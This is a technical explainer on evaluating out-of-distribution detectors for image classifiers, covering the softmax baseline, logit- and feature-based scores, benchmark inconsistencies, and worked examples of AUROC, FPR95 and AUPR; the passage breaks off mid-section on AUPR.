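# Evaluation protocols for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

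## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it tested?

An image classifier assigns every picture one label from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying pictures that fit none of those labels while the classifier is in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labeling it as a dish. Images from the same source and the same classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Images from another source are OOD images, or outliers, and in most tests they show nothing that the classifier has a label for.

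The field took shape when Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple detector and a set of reusable tests in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Researchers have since developed many other detectors, but the basic test has changed less. They still mix test images from the classifier's own dataset with images from a different one and measure how well a detector's score separates the two.

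### How a classifier arrives at a label

Most classifiers work in three stages, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write out compactly. The network first reduces the image $x$ to a vector of numbers, the features $\phi(x)$. (ViT-B/16, a widely used model, has 768 of them.) The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant for each class. The result is one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits:

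$$z = W\phi(x) + b$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer.

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Suppose the airplane's logits are 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If the logits were instead −9 and −6, one might read them as very little support for either animal, but "dog" would still get 95% because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

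In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, for example, Bendale and Boult (2015) show a network labelling a photograph of rocks "baseball" and a fish of an unknown kind "hammerhead". They found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class. Adding an "other" class doesn't solve the problem, because developers can only fill it with examples of things they thought of.

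Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training. A network trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two. If an airplane shares some of the features that distinguish dogs, the network will confidently label it "dog". Airplanes are easy to tell from dogs, but training didn't require the network to learn the difference.

### Why it became a safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on practical research problems in preventing machine learning accidents, has a section on systems that meet data unlike their training data. Such a system may perform badly and wrongly assess its performance as good. A medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that the case is never passed to a human. An automated check on whether a route is clear could fail without any sign if it relies on a trained model. The paper therefore sets two goals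 for a model on new data. It should often perform well, and it should detect "when it is performing badly" so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

Hendrycks and Gimpel open with the same worry and cite that paper for it. They write that classifiers often fail silently, with high confidence in predictions that are "woefully incorrect". They partly blame the exponential in softmax, since a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a great deal. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The top probability is therefore a poor direct measure of confidence, but a detector can still use it to rank images, because outliers tended to get a somewhat lower top probability than correctly classified images did.

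### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of shift

A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each image and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the detector flags the image if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. The simplest score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so a lower top probability gives a higher OOD score. Other scores use the logits directly, or measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they apply a scoring rule to a trained classifier without retraining it. Yang and colleagues point out that this matters in commercial use, where retraining can cost too much.

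Lowering the threshold $\lambda$ catches more outliers but also rejects more ordinary images. The classifier must still label the accepted images correctly, so a detector that reduces the classifier's accuracy has a drawback that its detection score doesn't measure.

That leaves the question of what the detector ought to flag. Researchers distinguish two ways in which new images can differ from the training data:

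- **Semantic shift** is a change in what the image shows, so that no known label is right. The airplane given to the cat-and-dog classifier is an example.
- **Covariate shift** is a change in how the image looks while its label stays right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which is still a photograph of a dog.

Papers agree less on the formal definitions than on the examples. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of images, that leaves the set of labels the same. They define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y)$, the distribution of labels, which also changes $P(X)$. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead define semantic shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ held fixed. Their definition is hard to reconcile with the airplane example,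 because adding airplanes clearly changes $P(X)$.

Most researchers want a detector to flag semantic shift and accept covariate shift. Yang and colleagues note a minority view that detectors should flag covariate shift too. They see some merit in this view for areas such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might handle only images that closely match its training data.

### The standard test

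Experiments often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, as the in-distribution dataset.

1. Train a classifier on the dataset's training images (50,000 in the case of CIFAR-10).
2. Run the dataset's held-out test images through the classifier and record an OOD score for each. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of them.
3. Do the same with images from a second dataset that shares no classes with the first, resizing them if necessary. A common choice is SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers.
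4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random outlier gets a more unusual score than a random ID image. Guessing earns 50% and perfect separation 100%.

This basic test labels each image by the dataset it came from, so nobody has to look at the images. That makes the test easy to run, but it also lets in labeling errors. If trucks are one of the classifier's classes and the second dataset contains a truck, that truck is still labeled an outlier, and a detector that correctly accepts it is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one of their CIFAR-10 outlier sets and 1,305 from another because of such overlaps.

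The in-distribution test set can also contain images that don't belong in it. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined suspect images in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found 655 images that show an identifiable object belonging to none of the classes, even though each image is labeled with one of them.

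### What the steps leave open

Two careful researchers can follow the same procedure and get quite different numbers. At the training step, they must choose a network and how many times to train it, since results vary from run to run. The first version of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for these detectors, reported one training run per method. Zhang and colleagues use three in its successor, except on ImageNet-1k. Researchers must also decide whether the classifier may train on a separate collection of outliers, which gives it help that an ordinary classifier lacks.

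It is unclear whether the ID images should include those that the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their in-distribution group in one passage as the correctly classified test images and in another as all of the test images. The choice matters because misclassified images tend to have low top probabilities, as outliers do.

Researchers have the most freedom in choosing the second dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes and on random noise. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. The choice has a large effect on the result. Rozumnyi and colleagues used their 655 mislabelled ImageNet images as an outlier set and tested many combinations of classifier and detector on it. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, every combination also accepted at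 least 51% of the outliers. For one strong classifier, the error rate with the best detector was 3.8 times as high on this set as on NINCO, an outlier set whose makers had checked every image.

The second dataset may differ from the first not only in its classes but also in its cameras, image processing or typical backgrounds. A score that reacts to any of these other differences will separate the two datasets even if it does not respond to the new classes. Wang and colleagues criticize tests that set ImageNet against Places, a collection of scene photographs, because semantic and covariate shift occur together in those tests.

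Many detectors also have adjustable settings, which some researchers chose using the same outliers they later tested on. Zhang and colleagues object that this leaks information about the test, and they set aside separate validation outliers for choosing the settings.

Researchers differ on which group they treat as "positive" when they measure a detector's performance. Zhang and colleagues use the outliers, and Rozumnyi and colleagues use the ID images. The choice changes measures that fix an error rate on one of the groups, but not AUROC. AUROC can also be computed without choosing a threshold, but anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one, usually without a sample of the outliers it will encounter.

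### How the task differs from its neighbours

Several other fields work on nearly the same problem under other names. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten classes, 0 to 9, can illustrate all of them. For OOD detection, a researcher trains a classifier on all ten digits and takes outliers from another dataset, such as the handwritten letters and characters in Omniglot.

**One-class anomaly detection** treats all the training images as a single "normal" group and checks only whether a new image differs from that group. With MNIST, a researcher might train on one digit and test whether the detector flags the other nine. There are no class labels and usually no classifier. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the central idea as learning a model of normality from normal data. The anomaly may be a different kind of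 object, such as a dog among cats, or a small physical flaw, such as a cut in a carpet.

**Open-set recognition** has the same goal as OOD detection, which is to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones, but its tests usually draw both groups from one dataset. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a general setup in which the researcher trains on K of a dataset's N classes and tests on all N. With MNIST, that could mean training on six digits and holding back four. The separation between the two fields looks largely historical. Wang and colleagues ran methods from each field on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The fields do differ on extra training data, which open-set researchers discourage but some OOD methods depend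 on.

**Misclassification detection** is the task of identifying images that the classifier has labeled incorrectly, whatever the reason. A researcher can test it using only MNIST, by trying to flag the digits that the classifier misreads. The images that should be flagged depend on the classifier, whereas outliers are the same for every classifier.

This last distinction bears on the safety motive for OOD detection. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that most papers on OOD detection state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but test something else. They give the example of a classifier for apes and bears. A meerkat is an outlier, and any label the classifier gives it will be wrong, so a detector should flag it whether the goal is to find outliers or failures. But the classifier may also mistake an ordinary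 bear for an ape. A detector that flags this bear has caught the kind of silent error that worried Hendrycks and Gimpel, yet the standard OOD test counts it as a false alarm. Jaeger and colleagues propose excluding misclassified images of known classes when testing detection of new classes, and scoring detectors on actual misclassifications when the aim is to prevent them. Shin and Kim report that feature-based detectors designed to find outliers are consistently worse than plain MSP at finding a classifier's own mistakes.

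## How does the maximum softmax probability baseline work?

The baseline's OOD score is the negative of the classifier's top softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

If a three-class classifier gives an image logits of 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. The top softmax probability is 20.1/23.8, or about 0.84, and the OOD score is its negative, −0.84.

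A second image has logits 12, 10 and 9, each 9 higher than the first image's. As in the cat-and-dog example, adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the top probability is again 0.84. MSP can't distinguish the two images, although their largest logits are 3 and 12. Scaling the logits down does change the top probability. Halving the first image's logits to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, for example, would lower it to 0.63.

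### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on three image classifiers. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and larger residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). The classifiers mislabelled 1.7%, 5.0% and 20.7% of their own test images, respectively. The outliers were synthetic noise and images from other datasets, resized where necessary.

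| Classifier trained on | Outliers | AUROC (%) | Average top probability on outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (characters in printed typefaces) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 | 87 |
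| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |

All of these results are far above chance, even where the probabilities are misleading. The CIFAR-100 classifier is more confident on pure noise than on photographs of scenes, and the digit classifier gives printed characters an average top probability of 92%.

In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel improved on their baseline by adding a decoder that reconstructs the input and training another small network to distinguish clean training images from blurred, rotated or noisy copies. On a newly trained MNIST classifier, this raised the AUROC against notMNIST from 87% to 100%. But it requires extra training and artificial examples of abnormal images, whereas MSP uses only the probabilities that the classifier already computes.

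### Why a misleading probability can still rank images

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier gave every real digit a top probability of 99% and every noise image 91%. The 91% would be untrustworthy, but a threshold of 95% would separate the two groups perfectly. Cubing the probabilities would turn them into 97% and 75%, which looks more sensible, but the ranking would stay the same. More generally, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) state in *ViM* that applying a strictly increasing function to a score doesn't change the evaluation.

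It remains to explain why outliers should get lower probabilities at all. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, offer two reasons. One is that a trained network works as a filter. Its later layers respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, and an outlier seldom contains those patterns in the usual combinations. Its feature vector therefore tends to be shorter and to point in an unusual direction. If we leave out the constant $b_k$, the logit of class $k$ is

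$$z_k = \|w_k\| \, \|\phi(x)\| \cos\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the class's weight vector and $\theta_k$ is its angle to the features. A shorter feature vector brings all the logits closer to zero, just as halving them did in the example above, and so lowers the top probability.

The other reason is that training spreads the weight vectors roughly evenly, so features pointing in an unusual direction don't line up well with any one class. Pearce and colleagues tested this on a small network that classified three MNIST digits, with pictures of clothing as outliers. They fixed the weight vectors in different arrangements and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but AUROC was high only when the vectors were evenly spread or trained as usual. We therefore can't judge how well MSP will work on a classifier from its accuracy.

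Li and colleagues also measured why MSP fails. In their experiments, outliers whose features overlapped with those of training images were a larger problem than the common worry, extreme softmax confidence on images far from the training data. Applying a different formula to the same features can't separate images to which the network gives the same features, which is part of why they argue that such scores measure the wrong thing.

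### Scores that use the logits

Most attempts to improve on MSP use information that the softmax step, or the layer before it, discards. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual image, although many of the original papers use the opposite sign.

The simplest change is to use the **maximum logit**:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

The maximum logit distinguishes the images with largest logits of 3 and 12. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because of a problem with large label sets. ImageNet contains many classes that look alike, such as breeds of dog. An ordinary photograph of a dog might have a logit of 12 for each of three similar breeds and much lower logits for all other classes. Its top probability is then only about 0.33, so MSP ranks it as more likely to be out-of-distribution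 than the image with logits 3, 1 and 0. The maximum logit ranks the two images the other way round.

The benefit of the maximum logit depends on the classifier. With CIFAR-10, whose classes are fairly distinct, Hendrycks and colleagues found average AUROCs of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit. With a classifier trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365, the maximum logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. On one type of random noise, however, it lowered the ImageNet classifier's AUROC from 89% to 79%.

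The **energy score** uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The name comes from models that assign low energy to likely data. For the two images in the opening example, the scores are −3.17 and −12.17. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how this relates to MSP:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

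The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Both terms tend to be larger for in-distribution images, so much of the useful difference cancels in the subtraction. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives an example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number from SVHN have top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies (the negative of the log-sum-exp) of −11.19 and −7.11.

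Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images, which would make energy a natural measure of how likely an image is. Training tends to do this but doesn't guarantee it, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to all of an image's logits. Their results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. Across six outlier sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, using energy instead of maximum softmax probability reduced the share of outliers wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on SVHN and on Textures, a collection of surface patterns.

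### Scores that use the features

The logits themselves discard some of the information in the features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in some ways without changing any logit. Distance-based scores computed from the features can respond to those changes.

The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, taking into account how much the training features vary in each direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes:

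$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

A deviation of 2 contributes $(2/4)^2 = 0.25$ in a direction where training images have a standard deviation of 4, but $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5.

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But the features of a softmax classifier need not be Gaussian, and they say only that the features "might" be. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Their main result of 99.1% also relies on making a small change to each image, as in an earlier detector called ODIN, and measuring distances at several layers, with settings chosen on validation samples.

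Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. Their **nearest-neighbour distance** avoids the assumption. They scale each feature vector to length one, $\hat\phi(x) = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

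$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \|\hat\phi(x) - \hat\phi_{(k)}\|$$

The detector used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. It has to store features for the training images, but it needs no class means or covariance matrix. Scaling removes differences in the features' length, so the detector uses only their direction.

Sun and colleagues compared four of these scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier. The figures are AUROC in percent. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are all scene datasets.

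| Score | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Energy | 91.2 | 98.1 | 95.6 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.8 | 73.6 | 98.6 | 92.9 | 69.6 | 86.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 95.5 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 94.6 |

A researcher would conclude that the Mahalanobis distance was clearly the best if they tested only on SVHN and iSUN, but much worse than the baseline if they tested on LSUN and Places365.

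### Changing the activations before scoring

Another approach is to alter the features and then calculate the logits and an ordinary score. Individual entries of the feature vector are called activations. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed that outliers tend to produce very high values in a few of them, which can push up a logit and make the classifier overconfident. **ReAct** clips every activation $h_j$ at a ceiling $c$:

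$$\bar h_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

They set $c$ so that 90% of activations on in-distribution images fall below it. Clipping at $c$ then removes the spikes from outliers' activations and leaves in-distribution images mostly unaffected. On an ImageNet classifier with four outlier sets, clipping raised the average AUROC of the energy score from 86.2% to 93.0% and that of MSP from 82.0% to 87.1%, so the spikes had been hurting the baseline as well. Clipping also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a developer can avoid this by using the original activations to label the images that the detector accepts.

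**ASH** does nearly the opposite. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the lowest activations to zero, often as many as 90% of them, and keep the highest. In the version called ASH-S, they then multiply the survivors by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the surviving activations}}\right)$$

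and calculate the energy score. This version reached an average AUROC of 95.1% on the same four ImageNet outlier sets. Removing the low activations without scaling up the rest gave 89.0%.

It is odd that a method that trims the highest activations and one that deletes the lowest should both help. In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute ASH's success to multiplying the surviving activations, and concluded that deleting the low ones does harm. When an image's activation is concentrated in a few spikes, the surviving sum is close to the total and the multiplier is small. When it is spread more evenly, as they found for familiar images, the multiplier is larger. On this account, both methods use the distribution of the activations, which MSP doesn't measure directly.

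That explanation doesn't always hold. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested the statistical condition it depends on in four standard setups and found that three violated the condition. The multiplier also assumes that activations can't be negative, which is false for many newer networks. On ViT-B/16, ASH-S had an AUROC of 22.7%, far worse than guessing, while the unmodified energy score had 72.4%.

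### Combining features and logits

**ViM**, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a distance in feature space with a logit score, because the distance can miss which class an image resembles and the logit score misses whatever the last layer discards. Wang and colleagues first find the main directions in which the training features vary. They then compute the residual $r(x)$, the part of a new image's features that lies outside those directions. A large residual means the features vary in a way that training images rarely do.

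They turn the length of the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class, multiplying it by a constant $\alpha$ so that on training images it is about as large as the usual top logit. The softmax probability of this extra class is the OOD score. It ranks images in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\|r(x)\| - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The second term is the energy score, so ViM amounts to energy plus a penalty for unfamiliar features. In effect, it gives the classifier a "none of these" option without needing outlier examples. On one large ImageNet model, ViM averaged 90.9% AUROC over four outlier sets, compared with 86.6% for the best other detector tested.

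### What an improvement over the baseline has to show

MSP became the standard baseline largely because it is easy to include in a comparison. It works with any softmax classifier, has no settings to choose and needs no access to the training data. Researchers still use it this way. For example, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, compares every other method against it.

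Hendrycks and Gimpel asked later researchers to calculate MSP on their own classifiers rather than copy the published numbers. MSP's error rate depends on the classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, SVHN as the outliers, and the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, MSP wrongly accepted 68% of outliers on Lee and colleagues' network, 60% on the one used for the nearest-neighbour comparison, and 48% on Liu and colleagues'. A new detector could therefore appear to cut errors by 20 percentage points merely because its inventors had trained a different classifier.

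They also recommended testing on a variety of datasets and architectures, and reporting the classifier's accuracy. The table of four scores and the failure of ASH-S on ViT-B/16 support the first recommendation. Accuracy matters because a method that changes the features can also change the predicted labels.

Even a consistent gain over MSP may not come from recognising new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced an outlier set designed to minimise covariate shift, so its images differ from ImageNet's mainly in the classes they show. On that set, modern detectors improved on MSP's AUROC by less than one percentage point. They were also more sensitive than MSP to covariate shift, and MSP was better in every experiment at finding images the classifier had misclassified.

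## What do AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 tell us?

Testing a detector produces thousands of scores, which a metric reduces to one number. An invented test with 20 ID images and 20 outliers shows how each metric does this and what it leaves out. In this example, a higher score means a more unusual image.

- **ID images:** 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 36, 55, 75
- **Outliers:** 11, 21, 45, 50, 57, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90

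The two groups are mostly separate, but two outliers have low scores (11 and 21) and two ID images have high ones (55 and 75).

Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected accuracy as a measure of detector performance because a detector can get high accuracy by always guessing the larger group. If 1 image in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

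Suppose we call the outliers "positive". The **true positive rate** (TPR) is then the share of outliers that the detector flags, and the **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of ID images that it flags by mistake. The example gives these rates at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Outliers flagged (TPR) | ID images flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| 56 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
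| 40 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 21 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, each outlier it passes moves the curve up by 1/20, and each ID image moves it right by 1/20. AUROC is the area under this curve.

Each step to the right adds a column to the area, and the height of the column is the share of outliers that score higher than that ID image. Adding up the columns therefore amounts to counting the pairs of images that the detector puts in the right order:

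$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{out}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $S_{\text{out}}$ and $S_{\text{ID}}$ are the scores of a random outlier and a random ID image, and a tie counts as half. The example has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs and no ties. The outlier with a score of 11 ranks above 5 ID images, and the one with a score of 21 ranks above 10. The next two each rank above 18, the nine with scores from 57 to 74 each rank above 19, and the top seven each rank above all 20. The outlier therefore ranks higher in 5 + 10 + 36 + 171 + 140 = 362 pairs, so the AUROC is 362/400, or 90.5%.

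AUROC stays the same if we call the ID images positive and reverse the sign of every score, because this doesn't change which pairs are ordered correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a guide, which they call debatable and imprecise, that rates an AUROC of 90% or more as "excellent". Our detector only just reaches that level, and it has to flag half of the ID images to catch 95% of the outliers.

### The two meanings of FPR95

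FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its value depends on which group is treated as positive, so the name refers to two different measures.

- **False-alarm version.** If outliers are positive, we set the threshold to catch 95% of them and count the ID images that the detector flags. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 outliers requires a threshold of 21, and 10 of the 20 ID images score at least that much. FPR95 is 50%.
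- **Missed-outlier version.** If ID images are positive, we set the threshold to accept 95% of them and count the outliers that the detector also accepts. Accepting 19 of the 20 ID images requires a threshold just above 55, and four outliers score less than that. FPR95 is 20%.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the false-alarm version of FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, uses the missed-outlier version, as do Rozumnyi and colleagues for their set of mislabelled ImageNet images. According to *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (Averly, 2023), "FPR95" in existing work often means the missed-outlier version.

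The choice of positive class changed between versions of the OpenOOD benchmark. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated ID images as positive. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues made outliers positive, citing the usual convention in machine learning and Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, although that paper had reported results both ways. Going by these definitions, FPR95 figures from the two versions aren't comparable, but the change doesn't affect AUROC.

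Software libraries also differ in which class is positive. Outliers are positive in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, whereas ID images are positive in detectors, another Python library. Users of torch-uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* have to specify the positive class. The same scores could therefore give different FPR95 values in two of these libraries without any mistake by the user.

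The choice of FPR95 definition can reverse a comparison. A second detector could mirror the one in our example, with ID scores equal to 100 minus our outlier scores and outlier scores equal to 100 minus our ID scores. Its AUROC would also be 90.5%, but its false-alarm FPR95 would be 20% and its missed-outlier FPR95 would be 50%, the opposite of ours, so each detector would be better under one definition. Readers can't convert one version of FPR95 into the other without the ROC curve, because the two versions describe different points on it.

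The missed-outlier version is closer to what a developer can do in practice. The developer can set its threshold using only ordinary images, which they already have, and keep that threshold for every outlier set. The false-alarm version needs a sample of outliers to set the threshold, and each new outlier set gives a new threshold. An average false-alarm FPR95 over six outlier sets therefore combines results from six different thresholds. However, the false-alarm version may be closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, which is how many false alarms they would have to accept to catch nearly all outliers.

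Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", the average of the two error rates when the detector accepts 95% of ID images:

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(5\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{FPR95}$$

Detection error adds no information to FPR95. A detector that detects every outlier still has a detection error of 2.5%, which is why that figure appears repeatedly in the reported results on random noise.

### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

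AUROC summarises the whole ROC curve and FPR95 describes one point on it, so the two can rank sets of outliers differently by difficulty. Liang and colleagues tested plain MSP on a CIFAR-100 classifier, using the missed-outlier version of FPR95. On shrunken photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, AUROC was 72.2% and FPR95 was 79.2%. On Gaussian noise, AUROC was better, at 84.3%, but FPR95 was worse, at 99.2%, meaning that the detector missed almost all the noise images at the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-100 images.

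The AUROC of 84.3% and the FPR95 of 99.2% for noise are compatible. The AUROC means that, on average, a noise image looked more unusual than about 84% of the ID images. The FPR95 means that almost no noise image scored above the threshold that flags the most unusual 5% of ID images. Most of the noise must therefore have scored higher than most ID images but below that threshold. If all the noise images had the same score, a threshold just below it would catch every one of them and flag about 16% of the ID images. The detector would then be good at catching noise for someone who can accept that many false alarms, but useless for someone who can accept only 5%.

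How much a new method appears to help can also depend on the metric. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, with the same shrunken photographs as outliers, replacing MSP with ODIN reduced FPR95 from 45.6% to 25.5% but raised AUROC only from 91.0% to 92.1%. AUPR with ID images as the positive class fell from 89.7% to 89.0%. An author who reported only one of these metrics could describe the same experiment as a large improvement, a small improvement or a slight decline.

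### What happens when outliers are rare

Benchmarks often contain about as many outliers as ID images, or at least a substantial share of them. In use, outliers may be much rarer. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is an outlier and a detector catches 95% of outliers while falsely flagging 5% of ordinary images. This would be a strong benchmark result, with an FPR95 of 5% under either definition. Among 100,000 images:

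- 100 are outliers, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 4,995.

Of the 5,090 alarms, only 95 are right, which is 1.9%. This share is the detector's **precision**. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers among all images, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where outliers are positive. With equal numbers of outliers and ordinary images, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. For half of its alarms to be right at a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to flag no more than about 1 ordinary image in 1,050 while still catching 95% of the outliers.

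The best-known result in the ODIN paper closely matches this example. With cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as outliers, ODIN reduced FPR95 to 4.3%, from 34.7% for MSP. If the outliers in the imagined stream of 100,000 images were like those photographs, MSP would catch about 65 of the 100 and ODIN about 96. Both would also raise 4,995 false alarms, because this version of FPR95 fixes the share of ID images flagged at 5%. Precision would therefore rise only from 1.3% to 1.9%, a difference that anyone dealing with the alarms would hardly notice.

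A detector with low precision can still be useful. If each alarm sends an image to a person, the reviewer looks at about 5,000 images instead of 100,000 and sees nearly all of the outliers. That could be worthwhile in medical screening, but the same proportion of false alarms would be much less acceptable in a vehicle that brakes at every alarm. We can't tell from the benchmark figures whether a detector is useful, because that depends on how common outliers are and how harmful each kind of error is.

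### AUPR and the share of outliers

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the TPR, also called recall. AUPR depends on how many outliers there are because precision does. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positive images in the test.

We can calculate AUPR for the example by going down the ranking, noting the precision each time we reach an outlier, and averaging the 20 values. The top seven outliers rank above every ID image, so precision is 100% at each of them. By the eighth outlier there has been one false alarm, so precision is 8/9, and so on down to 20/35 at the last outlier. The average is 91.5%. To see the effect of rarity, we can count each ID image several times and leave all the scores unchanged:

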